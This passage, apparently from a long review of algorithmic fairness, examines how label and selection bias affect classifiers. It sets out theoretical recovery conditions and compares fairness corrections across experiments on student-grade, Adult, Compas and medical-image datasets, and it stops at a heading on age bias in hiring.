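Blum and Stangl's main theorem also leaves the labels unchanged, but it uses a constraint on training instead of weights. Among classifiers with equal true positive rates across groups on the observed labels, training picks the one with the fewest observed errors. This is the optimal classifier only if the optimal classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased data and no other classifier that satisfies it appears more accurate.

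Suppose annotators flip 70% of B's positives to negatives. B's strong members then have 120 positive and 380 negative labels, and its weak members have 30 positive and 470 negative labels. Without the constraint, the strategy with the fewest observed errors accepts A's strong members and rejects everyone else, including all of B, for a total of 350. The constraint excludes that strategy because its true positive rate is 80% in A and zero in B.

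Accepting the strong members of both groups satisfies the constraint. The flips removed positives from B's strong and weak members in equal proportion, so the strong still have 120 of B's 150 observed positives, or 80%, the same share as in A. This classifier makes 610 observed errors. Rejecting everyone also satisfies the constraint but makes 650. Group A's correct labels prevent the rejection of B here, because a classifier that rejects all of B would have to reject all of A as well.

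If annotators flip 80% of B's positives, rejecting everyone becomes the better choice, with 600 errors against 640. The turning point is 75%. In general, with r as B's share of the population, the constraint recovers the optimal classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality means that the optimal classifier makes fewer observed errors than rejecting everybody would, and the lower one means that it makes fewer than accepting everybody would. Both are easier to satisfy when group B is small. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, both hold however strong the bias is, as long as some of B's positives and negatives remain.

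Flipping labels does more damage than deleting examples. Deleting 40% of B's positives reduces the factor β₊(1 − 2ν) from 1 to 0.6, while flipping 40% reduces it to 0.2. When Ceccon and colleagues biased real datasets, flipping labels likewise made models considerably more unfair than removing members of the disadvantaged group did.

For the 2,000 people, the methods can be compared by how much flipping each tolerates before the classifier starts rejecting B's strong members.

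| Method | Largest share of B's positives that annotators can flip |
|---|---|
| No correction | 37.5% |
| Kamiran and Calders' reweighing | about 61% |
| Jiang and Nachum's search, with demographic parity | about 67% |
| Equal opportunity constraint | 75% |
| Raising B's positives until B matches A | any share below 100% |

The method in the last row does best because it uses the most outside knowledge. If A's labels were wrong too, or the true base rates differed, it would match B to the wrong target.

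### Why equalized odds behaves differently

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates to the requirement of equal opportunity, and under labelling bias this addition rules out the optimal classifier. When annotators flip 40% of B's positives, 260 of B's 700 observed negatives are strong members. The optimal classifier accepts the strong members, so its measured false positive rate is 37% in B and 20% in A, although most of B's "false positives" are people the annotators mislabelled.

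A classifier can satisfy equalized odds on these labels without accepting or rejecting everybody, but only if it decides some cases at random. The most accurate such classifier still accepts B's strong members and rejects its weak ones. It equalizes the groups' error rates by making errors on A, randomly accepting 23% of A's weak members and rejecting 6% of its strong ones.

Deleting positives doesn't cause this problem, because B's observed negatives are all real and the false positive rate stays at 20% in both groups. Blum and Stangl give this summary of which methods can recover the optimal classifier.

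| Method | B's positives missing | B's positives flipped | Flipped labels and missing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting B to match A | yes | yes | no |
| Equal opportunity constraint | yes, if the inequalities hold | yes, if the inequalities hold | yes, if the inequalities hold |
| Equalized odds constraint | yes, if the inequalities hold | no | no |

They regard a demographic parity constraint as inadequate in all three cases. This seems too pessimistic for flipped labels alone, because flipping removes nobody from the data, so the optimal classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies the constraint. A later paper, Sharma and Deshpande's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2024), gives exact conditions for demographic parity. For the 2,000 people, these conditions give the same limit as equal opportunity, 75%.

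The success of equal opportunity depends on the annotators erring in only one direction. In the photograph collection, the annotators also labelled some unhappy women happy. Judged by those labels, the perfect classifier appears to miss some happy women, so an equal opportunity constraint would exclude it.

### Small datasets and unequal base rates

Blum and Stangl's proofs assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested the result for missing positives on synthetic data, using an equalized odds constraint. Their classifier was a logistic regression with seven parameters, and the minority made up 20% of the population. On average, it agreed with the optimal classifier on 84% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, training without the constraint was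 still better when 20% or less of the minority's positives were missing. The task was hard, because each true label had a 40% chance of disagreeing with the optimal classifier, but real models have far more than seven parameters.

Failures were larger when the optimal classifier accepted the two groups at different rates. Akpinar and colleagues had it accept 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, then removed 40% of the minority's positives. The constrained classifier agreed with the optimal one on only 42% of the minority, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

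Equal opportunity has the same weakness. If only 300 of B's 1,000 members were strong, B would have 240 truly positive members among the strong and 140 among the weak. A classifier that accepted only the strong would have a true positive rate of 63% in B and 80% in A. The constraint would exclude this optimal classifier even if every label were correct.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied how noisy the minority's labels were compared with the majority's. The constrained classifier got worse for the minority as the error rates moved apart, and they showed that this happens because the optimal classifier no longer satisfies equalized odds.

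### Extending the proof to other populations

Few real populations consist of people with a true probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. Sharma and Deshpande set out to relax this assumption. They start from a formula for the observed probability in group B under Blum and Stangl's biases:

observed probability = (1 − ν)p / (c + (1 − c)p), where c = β₋/β₊

If no examples are missing, or positives and negatives go missing equally often, c is 1 and the formula reduces to the straight line of label bias. If there are no flips, the formula multiplies the odds by a constant. Either way, people with a higher true probability also have a higher observed one, so a fairness constraint on the biased data amounts to choosing a cutoff for each group. The decisions are right as long as both cutoffs, converted back into true probabilities, fall between η and 1 − η, where no one's true probability lies. Sharma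 and Deshpande used this to prove that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

Sharma and Deshpande then let the noise vary from person to person, up to a maximum below 1/2, and state that the same inequalities guarantee recovery if the groups have equal base rates. The result also requires the optimal classifier to be fair to begin with, a condition they state in their more general theorems. Equal base rates don't ensure this. Suppose half of each group is strong and half is weak, and the true probabilities are 0.8 for the strong and 0.2 for the weak in A, but 0.6 and 0.4 in B. Both base rates are 50%, but accepting only the strong gives true positive rates of 80% in A and 60% in B, so the optimal classifier violates equal opportunity.

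One of these covers any distribution of true probabilities by letting the classifier abstain. If abstaining is penalized less than a likely error, the best policy is to make no decision about people whose true probabilities are in the middle, which creates the missing gap artificially. Under the same inequalities, a classifier trained with the constraint on the biased data makes the same decisions as this policy for everyone the policy decides about. Somebody else then has to decide the uncertain cases, and there may be many.

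Another theorem allows any distribution and any type of classifier, provided that the optimal classifier is robust. Robustness means that it would remain the most accurate choice if the true probabilities changed slightly, by an amount that Sharma and Deshpande call ε. If no examples are missing, their conditions reduce to

ν ≤ ε / r

If ε is 0.05 and B is a fifth of the population, the constraint can work even when annotators flip up to 25% of B's positives. If B is half the population, the limit is 10%. When examples are missing, the share of B's positives that remains must also be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the share of its negatives that remains (0.95 to 1.05 times if ε is 0.05). Sharma and Deshpande stress that recovery is possible even from extreme under-representation, but this theorem requires that the data keeps B's positives and negatives at nearly the same rate. Biased labels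 also give no direct way to measure ε, which is a property of the true probabilities.

They also consider bias that accumulates over several stages of a data pipeline. In the example of the 2,000 people, if each stage flipped 10% of B's remaining positive labels, the total share flipped would pass the 75% limit at the fourteenth stage.

The more recent *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) shares the two proofs' goal of predicting unbiased labels after training on biased ones, but it requires the user to supply an explicit model of how the unbiased data became biased. The method can therefore be adapted to different kinds of annotators, but somebody has to know which kind labelled the data.

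In image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues found in 2026 that fairness constraints did not close the gap between groups when the label errors were systematic. They attribute this to biased labels distorting the internal features a neural network learns, while the constraints act only on its outputs. Blum and Stangl's theorem does not cover this problem because it is about the best of all possible classifiers on fixed features, whereas a neural network has to learn its features from the biased labels.

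## Experiments that add a known bias to clean data

The proofs and the example of 2,000 invented people concern ideal classifiers, which capture the relationship between features and labels exactly. Real classifiers have to learn this relationship from limited data. To see how well corrections work for real classifiers, researchers treat a real dataset's labels as true, add a known bias to the training examples and test the classifier on the unaltered labels. Legast and colleagues used this method to test reweighing against both label bias and selection bias.

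### Taking points off men's grades

Legast and colleagues wanted data in which men and women already did about equally well, so they used records from a Portuguese course and from the Open University, which teaches online. Men passed slightly less often than women in both, so they treated men as the disadvantaged group.

| Dataset | Students | Share of men | Pass rate | Men's pass rate minus women's |
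|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course | 649 | 41% | 85% | −5.7 points |
| Portuguese course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 81% | 0 |
| Open University, STEM course | 7,040 | 82% | 48% | −2.5 points |
| Open University, social science course | 7,632 | 12% | 49% | −2.6 points |

The balanced version is the data from the Portuguese course, with passing girls removed at random until the girls and boys matched in number and pass rate.

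To create label bias, they changed each student's score and then applied the original pass mark:

biased score = true score − β × (half the range of scores) + noise

The subtraction applies only to men, and the noise applies to everyone. The strength of the bias, β, ranged from 0 to 0.9 in the comparison of methods. If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a β of 0.2 takes two points off every boy's grade. Ignoring the noise, only boys with a 10 or 11 go from passing to failing. The Open University records contain only four results (withdrawn, fail, pass and distinction), so Legast and colleagues converted these to numbers first.

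This penalty differs from the annotators in the earlier example, who rejected 40% of B's positives whether they were strong or weak. It affects only the boys who passed narrowly, and weights can undo it more easily. Suppose a student's features predict a grade of m, and actual grades scatter around m in a logistic distribution, a kind of bell curve, with the same spread s for everyone. Then

true odds of passing = exp((m − 10)/s)

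and taking d points off gives

observed odds of passing = exp((m − 10 − d)/s) = true odds × exp(−d/s)

Every boy's odds shrink by the same factor, as they do under selection bias. Real grades won't fit this distribution exactly, and the added noise makes the result less exact. Still, the shared factor makes the label bias that Legast and colleagues add easier to correct by reweighing than uniform flipping is.

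The experiments on selection bias used the three forms described at the beginning. One removes men at random. Another, called self-selection, is more likely to remove men with lower scores. The third, malicious selection, removes men who passed and women who failed. The comparison of corrections leaves out random removal because it hardly affected the classifiers. It also leaves out the unbalanced Portuguese dataset because its groups' pass rates differ too much to treat as equal.

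The results below are for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Legast and colleagues also tried single trees and neural networks, but the forests were the most accurate and stable.

### Eight corrections compared

Reweighing and massaging change the training data. The other six methods work as follows:

- Leaving out the sensitive attribute means that the classifier never sees a student's sex.
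- Equalized odds post-processing changes some finished predictions at random until both groups have similar error rates. A calibrated version replaces the scores of randomly chosen people with their group's average.
- Reject option classification changes predictions close to the cutoff. Men just below it pass and women just above it fail, until a chosen fairness measure looks right. Legast and colleagues ran it with demographic parity, with equal opportunity and with the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

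They left out methods that impose a fairness constraint during training, because these can accept weaker members of a group in place of stronger ones.

They judged each method by accuracy, demographic parity, equalized odds and two measures of individual fairness. One measures whether similar students get similar predictions, and the other measures how unevenly errors fall on individuals. "Close to fair" in the table means close to the results of a forest trained on unaltered data. The ratings exclude the most extreme levels of bias.

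| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | mostly helps | close to fair | close to fair |
| Massaging | mostly helps | adds much unfairness | adds much unfairness |
| Leaving out sex | mostly helps | close to fair | close to fair |
| Equalized odds | no help or some harm | no help or some harm | no help or some harm |
| Equalized odds, calibrated | no help or some harm | adds much unfairness | adds much unfairness |
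| Reject option, demographic parity | close to fair | adds much unfairness | adds much unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | varies | varies | adds much unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | varies | varies | no help or some harm |

Reweighing performed as the theory predicts. Under both kinds of selection bias, accuracy improved or stayed close to that of the uncorrected forest, and the gap between men's and women's pass rates stayed small, with slight exceptions in the balanced Portuguese data.

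This success came partly because the task was easy. On the full Open University data, selection bias barely affected even uncorrected forests unless it was extreme. Records of online activity and coursework already showed who was likely to pass, so sex added little to the forests' predictions. When Legast and colleagues removed those records and kept only nine background features, selection bias made the uncorrected forests clearly less fair. But label bias seriously reduced accuracy and fairness even with all the features.

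Reweighing mostly helped against label bias, but several other methods did better, and reweighing reduced accuracy when the bias was strong. A likely reason is that it pulls both groups towards the overall rate in the biased data. If the penalty cuts men's pass rate on the STEM course from 48% to 10%, the overall rate falls to 17%, although about 48% of each group really passed.

Another rebalancing method, FairBatch, keeps adjusting how many examples of each group it draws for each training step. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares it with ordinary training on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, after adding label bias. At a bias level of 0.2, FairBatch reached 80.3% accuracy, against 84.8% for ordinary training, and its demographic parity gap was slightly larger. At a bias level of 0.4, its accuracy was 72.1%, against 77.0%, and the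 gap was about 25 points for both methods.

Massaging narrowed the gaps between the groups in almost every test with label bias, but it improved accuracy only moderately and sometimes reduced it. It is apparently easier to equalize the groups' rates than to restore correct predictions. In the experiments on synthetic data in *ProbLog4Fairness*, standard corrections also generally made predictions fairer but had limited accuracy on unbiased data.

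Under selection bias, massaging did harm because it changed correct labels. Self-selection was the worst case. The men left in the data look stronger than the women, so a correction should lower the predictions for men. But massaging and reject option classification only ever raise men's outcomes and lower women's, which adds to the distortion. Somebody who mistakes missing data for harsh labelling can therefore make a classifier less fair by trying to correct it.

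### Why leaving out sex worked

Leaving out the sensitive attribute was the simplest of the eight methods and often among the best, but two features of the data favoured it.

In the clean data, men and women had nearly the same pass rates. Legast and colleagues could therefore assume that sex was of little use for predicting who would really pass, and that in the biased data it mainly indicated who had lost points. If men passed less often for reasons that the other features didn't capture, a classifier that didn't use sex would overestimate men's chances of passing and underestimate women's.

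The other features also had to reveal little about a student's sex. Legast and colleagues expect that the method would have done worse if those features had been more strongly correlated with sex.

Even in these conditions, leaving out sex reduced accuracy when the label bias affected most of the dataset. The example of the 2,000 invented people shows why. A classifier that doesn't see the group treats both groups equally. It gives every strong person a probability of 0.8 × (1 − rν), where r is group B's share of the population and ν is the share of B's positives that annotators flip. If B is 82% of the population, like the men on the STEM course, this probability falls below 0.5 once annotators flip 46% of B's positives, and the classifier wrongly rejects the strong members of both groups. If B is 12% of the population, like the men on the social science course, the classifier accepts the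 strong members of both groups however many of B's positives annotators flip.

### Testing the same models on biased labels

Researchers usually test a fairness method on data with the same bias as the training data. Legast and colleagues measured the effect of this by testing every model twice, once on unaltered data and once on biased data.

With label bias on the STEM course, the ranking of the methods changed greatly. Reject option classification with demographic parity or equal opportunity did best when measured on the unaltered labels, but on the biased labels both versions seemed to do badly on fairness and accuracy. Massaging, leaving out sex, and equalized odds post-processing looked good on the biased labels, but all three had lost a great deal of accuracy when measured on the unaltered ones.

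As with the 200 photographs, even a perfect classifier looks inaccurate when it is tested against biased labels. If the penalty cuts men's pass rate from 48% to 10%, a classifier that is right about every student on the STEM course has a measured accuracy of only about 69%.

As expected, demographic parity gave the same result on both sets of labels, but selection bias distorted it more than any other measure. Under malicious selection on the STEM course, reweighing and leaving sex out of the model's inputs improved both accuracy and fairness when tested on the unaltered data. When tested on the biased data, they seemed to reduce accuracy and leave demographic parity no better. Massaging appeared to close the demographic parity gap on the biased data, but it did so by discriminating against women. Self-selection has the opposite effect on the test and can make an unfair model look fair, because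 the men who remain in the test data are unusually strong.

Legast and colleagues found no reliable way to infer the fair results from the biased ones. On the unaltered data, several methods improved both accuracy and every fairness measure. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy that many studies report may therefore come partly from their test labels.

### Flipping labels and removing people

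The student data have nearly equal base rates and, apparently, few features that reveal a student's sex. Most of the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used have neither property. They flipped 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, tested on the original labels, and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the true positive rate was for the disadvantaged group than for the other group. The last column shows this gap when the training data had correct labels but no members of the disadvantaged group. The classifiers are logistic regressions for the first five datasets and neural networks for the two sets of medical images.

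| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 21 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 29 |
| Crime (low-crime areas), not white | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 28 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| Compas (no new offence), African Americans | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
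| Folktables (employment), not white | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs), dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 11 |

On the Adult dataset, the classifier trained without added bias identified 53% of the women with high incomes. That fell to 40% when 20% of the labels were flipped and to 7% when 80% were flipped, while the rate for men stayed at about 60%. On the chest X-rays, the classifier identified 44% of the women with disease when no labels were flipped and 3% when all of them were.

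The small gaps for Compas are misleading. Flipping every positive label of African American defendants reduced their true positive rate from 68% to 7%, but it also reduced the rate for white defendants from 85% to 22%. The gap shrank slightly, although the classifier now missed most people who did not reoffend. A support vector classifier, another common type of model, identified none of these people in either group, so its equal opportunity gap was zero.

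None of these classifiers was given the sensitive attribute. In Adult this did little to protect women, because the other features revealed their sex. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much the other features revealed by training a second classifier to predict the group from them. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, 0.98 for race in Crime and above 0.99 for sex in the X-rays. It was only about 0.69 in Compas and 0.68 in Folktables, where a classifier can't easily treat the groups differently and the flipped labels affect both.

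To check whether these proxies were responsible, they removed the features most closely related to the group one at a time. Flipped labels then widened the gap less, especially in Adult, which had the stronger proxies. So the good results from leaving out sex in the student data probably don't extend to datasets like Adult, where a classifier can infer the missing attribute from the proxies.

Removing people did much less harm than flipping their labels. Removing 80% of women from Adult's training data changed the gap by about one point. Removing all of them raised it to 21 points, the same gap that resulted from flipping a fifth of their positive labels. In Crime, and for unmarried people in Adult, the gap shrank when the group was absent. These results fit Legast and colleagues' finding that random removal has little effect, and they suggest that adding more members of a group may achieve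 little even if their labels are correct.

Adding people to a dataset can widen the gap between groups when some labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the positive labels, then compared including the whole disadvantaged group with leaving it out. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. The difference was 13 points for unmarried people in Adult, 11 in Crime and 9 in German, but only 1 point for women in Adult and in Folktables. Including the group gave a smaller gap for Compas and the X-rays, by 2 or 3 points.

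Only the result for unmarried people clearly exceeds the variation between repetitions. In Crime, for example, the difference of 11 points has a standard deviation of 17. The experiment is therefore better evidence that including people with biased labels often brings no benefit than that it usually does harm. Ceccon and colleagues did not test reweighing, but duplicating members of a group or giving them more weight would rely on the same flipped labels.

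Ceccon and colleagues recommend giving testing priority over training for scarce, carefully labelled examples from disadvantaged groups. Legast and colleagues found that training without the disadvantaged group can also work under selection bias, if the groups have similar base rates and enough good data remains about the other group. Both teams warn against reading too much into such results, and Ceccon and colleagues explicitly reject them as an excuse for neglecting inclusion.

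### Collecting more labels with the same bias

A common remedy for unfair classifiers is to add new examples, which people have to label. In 2022, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the new labels have the same bias as the old ones. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled next, to make better use of a small budget.

The experiments compared five ways of choosing which example to label next. Random sampling picks any example, and uncertainty sampling picks the one the current classifier is least sure about. Adaptive sampling often picks from whichever group the classifier currently predicts less accurately, and a variant combines this with uncertainty sampling. Fair active learning weighs the classifier's uncertainty against the expected improvement in a fairness measure. All five treat the labels they receive as correct.

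In one experiment on the Adult dataset, Li and colleagues treated recorded income as a biased substitute for another quantity, such as the income a person deserves for their skills. They created the true labels by changing the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women had the same base rate as men. The classifier started with labels for five men and five women, and the algorithm then requested up to 200 labels, one at a time. They averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data.

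With fair active learning, the classifier became less fair on the true labels, although it appeared to become fairer on the recorded ones. On the true labels, it was less accurate for women than for men from the start, and the gaps in accuracy and true positive rate both grew as the dataset did. On the recorded labels, it was more accurate for women, and both gaps shrank as labels were added. Somebody who used the recorded labels and stopped after about 80 could have reported success.

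This happens because Adult records 31% of men but only 11% of women as positive, so the simulation has to change about 22% of the negative women to positive. The recorded labels then miss 64% of the women who are truly positive. A classifier that reproduced the recorded labels perfectly would find every positive man but only 36% of the positive women, and training on more of these labels brings a classifier closer to that result.

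Part of the accuracy gap comes from the simulation itself. Li and colleagues chose the women at random, so no feature can identify them. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong about roughly a fifth of women, however the labels were collected. The growing gap in true positive rates is better evidence of harm.

Their other experiment used real people's labels for 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English. A group of 170 crowd workers had judged whether the tweets were offensive, with about ten workers judging each one. For every tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and the other tweets. They used earlier majority votes as the true labels, each from at least three workers who had been instructed to judge the context instead of particular words. The classifier started with ten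 tweets and received ten more in each of 60 rounds.

With uncertainty sampling, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of tweets approached zero when measured against the observed labels but widened when measured against the majority labels. The other four strategies showed a similar pattern.

The biased labels also made it look as if the wrong group needed help. In both experiments, predictions looked better for the group that the labels disadvantaged. Adaptive sampling requests more labels for the group with lower measured accuracy, so in Adult it would tend to request more for men. The biased labels were also a poor basis for choosing between strategies. In both experiments, Li and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling looked the fairest of the five strategies on the observed labels but was the least fair on the true ones.

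Collecting data can still be useful. The harm came from collecting labels with the same bias as before, and Li and colleagues want algorithms that account for this.

### Bias that follows a rule

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how to bias the labels, and that choice can favour a particular correction. Legast and colleagues subtract the same number of points from every man's score. Apart from the noise, this keeps the men in the right order, so lowering the cutoff for men corrects the bias. Reject option classification with demographic parity lowers it until the groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. That is the right target in these datasets, so it is not surprising that this method did best.

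Ceccon and colleagues flip a fixed share of positive labels, and the Adult simulation changes the labels of women chosen at random, so neither rule depends on a person's other features. But real annotators tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of examples. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examined human labels for CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that people confuse images with similar features. Methods for learning from wrong labels performed very differently on these mistakes than on simulated ones. According to *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), models do substantially worse with human errors than with randomly flipped labels.

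Human errors can be less harmful than simulated ones. *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a benchmark for classifying text, found that an uncorrected model generalized much better with real errors than with the same amount of simulated ones. But many of the correction methods worked only on the simulated errors. None of these three studies concerns bias between groups of people, so they can't show whether simulations overstate or understate the damage from annotator bias. But they give a reason to doubt that a correction that works on simulated errors will work on real ones.

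Methods can also perform quite differently under the same simple rule for adding bias. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), many leading fairness methods became erratic when their training data contained added label bias or too few members of a group. Jiang and Nachum's reweighting was among the more stable methods when group members were missing. The paper lists its simple model of bias as a limitation because it cannot address the causes of bias in real data.

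The labels treated as clean may already be biased. Legast and colleagues chose datasets in which men and women pass at similar rates, but biases that cancel each other out can also produce similar rates. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they added no bias to them. Compas, for instance, still contains whatever bias policing put into the records. These experiments can measure how well a method removes the added bias, but not how it deals with bias that was already there.

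The tweet experiment comes closest to real annotator bias because people wrote both sets of labels. But one set uses only the most biased worker's label for each tweet, which Li and colleagues describe as a worst case. An ordinary dataset would usually combine several workers' labels. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the majority labels may be biased against African American English, in which case the experiment would understate the harm.

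## Student grades: a benchmark with both biased and actual outcomes

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the rule that made the labels biased. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders collected biased labels from people instead. They took records of whether students had passed an exam and asked volunteers to guess the results from short descriptions. The volunteers underrated boys. Researchers can therefore train a classifier on the guesses and test it on the real results. Lenders's doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

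### Guessing grades from a profile

The records come from two Portuguese secondary schools in 2005 and 2006. Legast and colleagues used part of the same collection when they took points off boys' grades. Lenders and Calders left out students with a final grade of zero and kept 856 records, half for girls and half for boys. Each record covers one student in one course, either mathematics or Portuguese, so some students appear twice. Grades run from 0 to 20, and 10 is a pass. In these records, 84.3% of the girls and 80.8% of the boys passed. Lenders and Calders assume that these results are fair to both sexes, because everyone could sit the exam and teachers usually grade by set criteria.

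The 107 participants came from social media and websites where people fill in each other's surveys. About 69% were women, and most were under 25. Each participant saw eight profiles, four of boys and four of girls, and every record received one guess. A profile consisted of a first name and eight facts, such as study time, absences, alcohol consumption and the parents' education. Participants ranked the eight students by expected performance and predicted a grade for each.

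Lenders expected people who never saw the exams to fall back on stereotypes, and she encouraged this in most of them by showing them unflattering information about boys before they guessed. About a third of the participants saw three example students: two boys with grades of 5 and 10, and a girl with a 17. Another 38% saw a chart of risk factors that hurt boys more than girls. It showed that more than six absences made boys about 15% more likely to fail, and girls only about 4%. The remaining 30% saw neither.

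A pilot study with more than 150 people had tested whether this would work. Everyone judged the same eight profiles, but some participants saw them with the sexes swapped. For three profiles, the version with a girl's name received significantly higher grades, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence across eight tests. A fourth profile described a student who studied little and drank a lot. Without any prompt, the girl's version received 0.6 points less than the boy's, but after the chart it received 3 points more. The profiles of stereotypically good students showed no effect of sex.

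### Turning the guesses into labels

Lenders describes two ways to turn the guesses into pass and fail labels. One uses the predicted grades, with 10 as the pass mark. The other uses each participant's ranking, giving the top two students a pass and the bottom two a fail, while the middle four keep their actual result.

| Girls / boys | Exam results | Labels from predicted grades | Labels from rankings |
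|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a pass | 84% / 81% | 88% / 73% | 76% / 58% |
| Passing students wrongly labelled "fail" | – | 12% / 23% | 15% / 30% |
| Failing students wrongly labelled "pass" | – | 84% / 54% | 25% / 9% |

Both versions disadvantage boys, but many of the errors have little to do with sex. The predicted grades are right for 74% of the students, while guessing "pass" every time would be right for 83%. For girls the predicted grades are almost uninformative, since 88% of those who passed and 84% of those who failed were predicted to pass. The ranking labels agree with the exam results for 79% of students, but half of those labels are the exam results themselves.

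Lenders used the ranking labels in her experiments because the predicted grades produce many undeserved passes, while most fairness methods deal with undeserved fails. She warns that researchers who simulate bias may shape it to suit their own methods, and her choice of labels is a mild case of the same problem.

The participants' errors were also spread very unevenly. Among boys who studied less than two hours a week, 36% had passed but got a "fail" label from the rankings, compared with 16% of the other boys. Reweighing can't account for such differences within a group.

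Participants gave undeserved fails to 32% of the girls who studied little, almost as high a share as for boys who studied little, and to 8% of the other girls. But 43% of the boys studied that little, compared with 21% of the girls. If the boys had studied as much as the girls, and participants had treated each kind of boy as before, the overall share of boys with an undeserved fail would drop from 25% to 20%, compared with 13% for girls. More than a third of the gap between boys and girls therefore comes from a stereotype about lazy students that participants applied to both sexes. This part of the gap isn't annotator bias in the strict sense, because participants judged comparable boys and girls alike. Heavy drinkers show the same pattern, with undeserved fails for 34% of the boys and 37% of the girls.

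### Four corrections, tested on both sets of labels

Lenders trained classifiers on the ranking labels with four corrections:

- Massaging switches labels close to the boundary between pass and fail.
- Situation testing compares each student with similar boys and similar girls, and corrects labels that look discriminatory.
- Meta-fair learning builds the most accurate classifier it can find under a fairness constraint.
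- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains an ordinary classifier again and again, with different weights on the examples, until the predictions are fair enough.

The last of these is the closest to rebalancing and resembles Jiang and Nachum's search for weights. The target for both it and meta-fair learning was demographic parity. Meta-fair learning builds its own classifier, but Lenders combined the other corrections with neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions.

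Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than no correction when measured against the exam results. Lenders calls this a form of window dressing, in which more boys pass but not necessarily those who deserve to. Both methods looked effective when measured against the biased labels. Situation testing did better on the exam results, especially with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning was acceptably accurate but left a fairly large gap. Massaging and situation testing both change labels, so their different results presumably depend on which labels they change.

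Reweighing was not among the four methods tested, but its weights can be calculated from the counts. Applied to the ranking labels, they would give both sexes a weighted pass rate of 67%, although more than 80% of each sex passed the exam. Boys' odds of a pass would rise by a factor of 1.46, but would need to rise by a factor of about 3 to match their actual pass rate. Girls' odds would fall by about a third, although they should rise.

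With the labels from predicted grades, the weighted pass rate would be 80% for both sexes, which is close to the truth. Reweighing would then get each sex's pass rate about right, but the model would still have to learn which students pass from guesses that don't reliably separate them from those who fail. Reweighing's success on this benchmark could therefore depend heavily on how Lenders and Calders converted the guesses into labels, a choice unrelated to how biased the participants were.

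### Do fairness and accuracy still conflict?

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared ten methods on the same students. One method, prevalence sampling, rebalances the data by drawing more examples from some groups and fewer from others. Another flips labels. The rest remove information about the group from the data, penalize or constrain unfairness during training, or set a separate cutoff for each group. Defrance and colleagues trained a small neural network on the participants' labels, ran each method at five strengths and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

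Defrance and colleagues found the familiar trade-off on the biased labels, where fairer models were less accurate, but on the exam results fairness and accuracy rose together. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results, so anyone who picked a method by its score on the biased labels would tend to pick badly. Defrance and colleagues state this for the methods as a whole and don't single out prevalence sampling. In their tests on US census data, methods that change the training data had difficulty reaching low levels of unfairness.

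Fairness and accuracy rose together partly because boys' and girls' actual pass rates differ by only 3.5 points, so bringing the predictions for the two sexes closer together usually brings them closer to the exam results too. Where true base rates differ more, bringing predictions together can do harm, as it did in Ionescu and colleagues' simulated diagnoses. Because most students passed, a method can also improve on both measures just by passing more of them. A classifier that passed everyone would be useless, but it would be right for 83% of the students and show no gap between the sexes.

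Lenders's results only partly match this pattern, since two of her methods became fairer and less accurate on the exam results. The two teams used different classifiers and settings, and some disagreement is to be expected with so few students. Each of Lenders's ten test sets holds about 86 students, of whom about 15 failed. In both studies, the biased labels were a poor guide to which methods worked.

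Lenders cautions against generalizing from one small dataset. The participants were not teachers, and they had far less information than most professional annotators. Each record has only one guess, so nobody can use this dataset to test whether a majority vote would have removed the errors. The exam results may also reflect unequal chances to prepare, for instance because some families could pay for private lessons. Defrance and colleagues call the results "unbiased" for short, but they too assume that some bias probably remains.

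### Employers who prefer younger applicants

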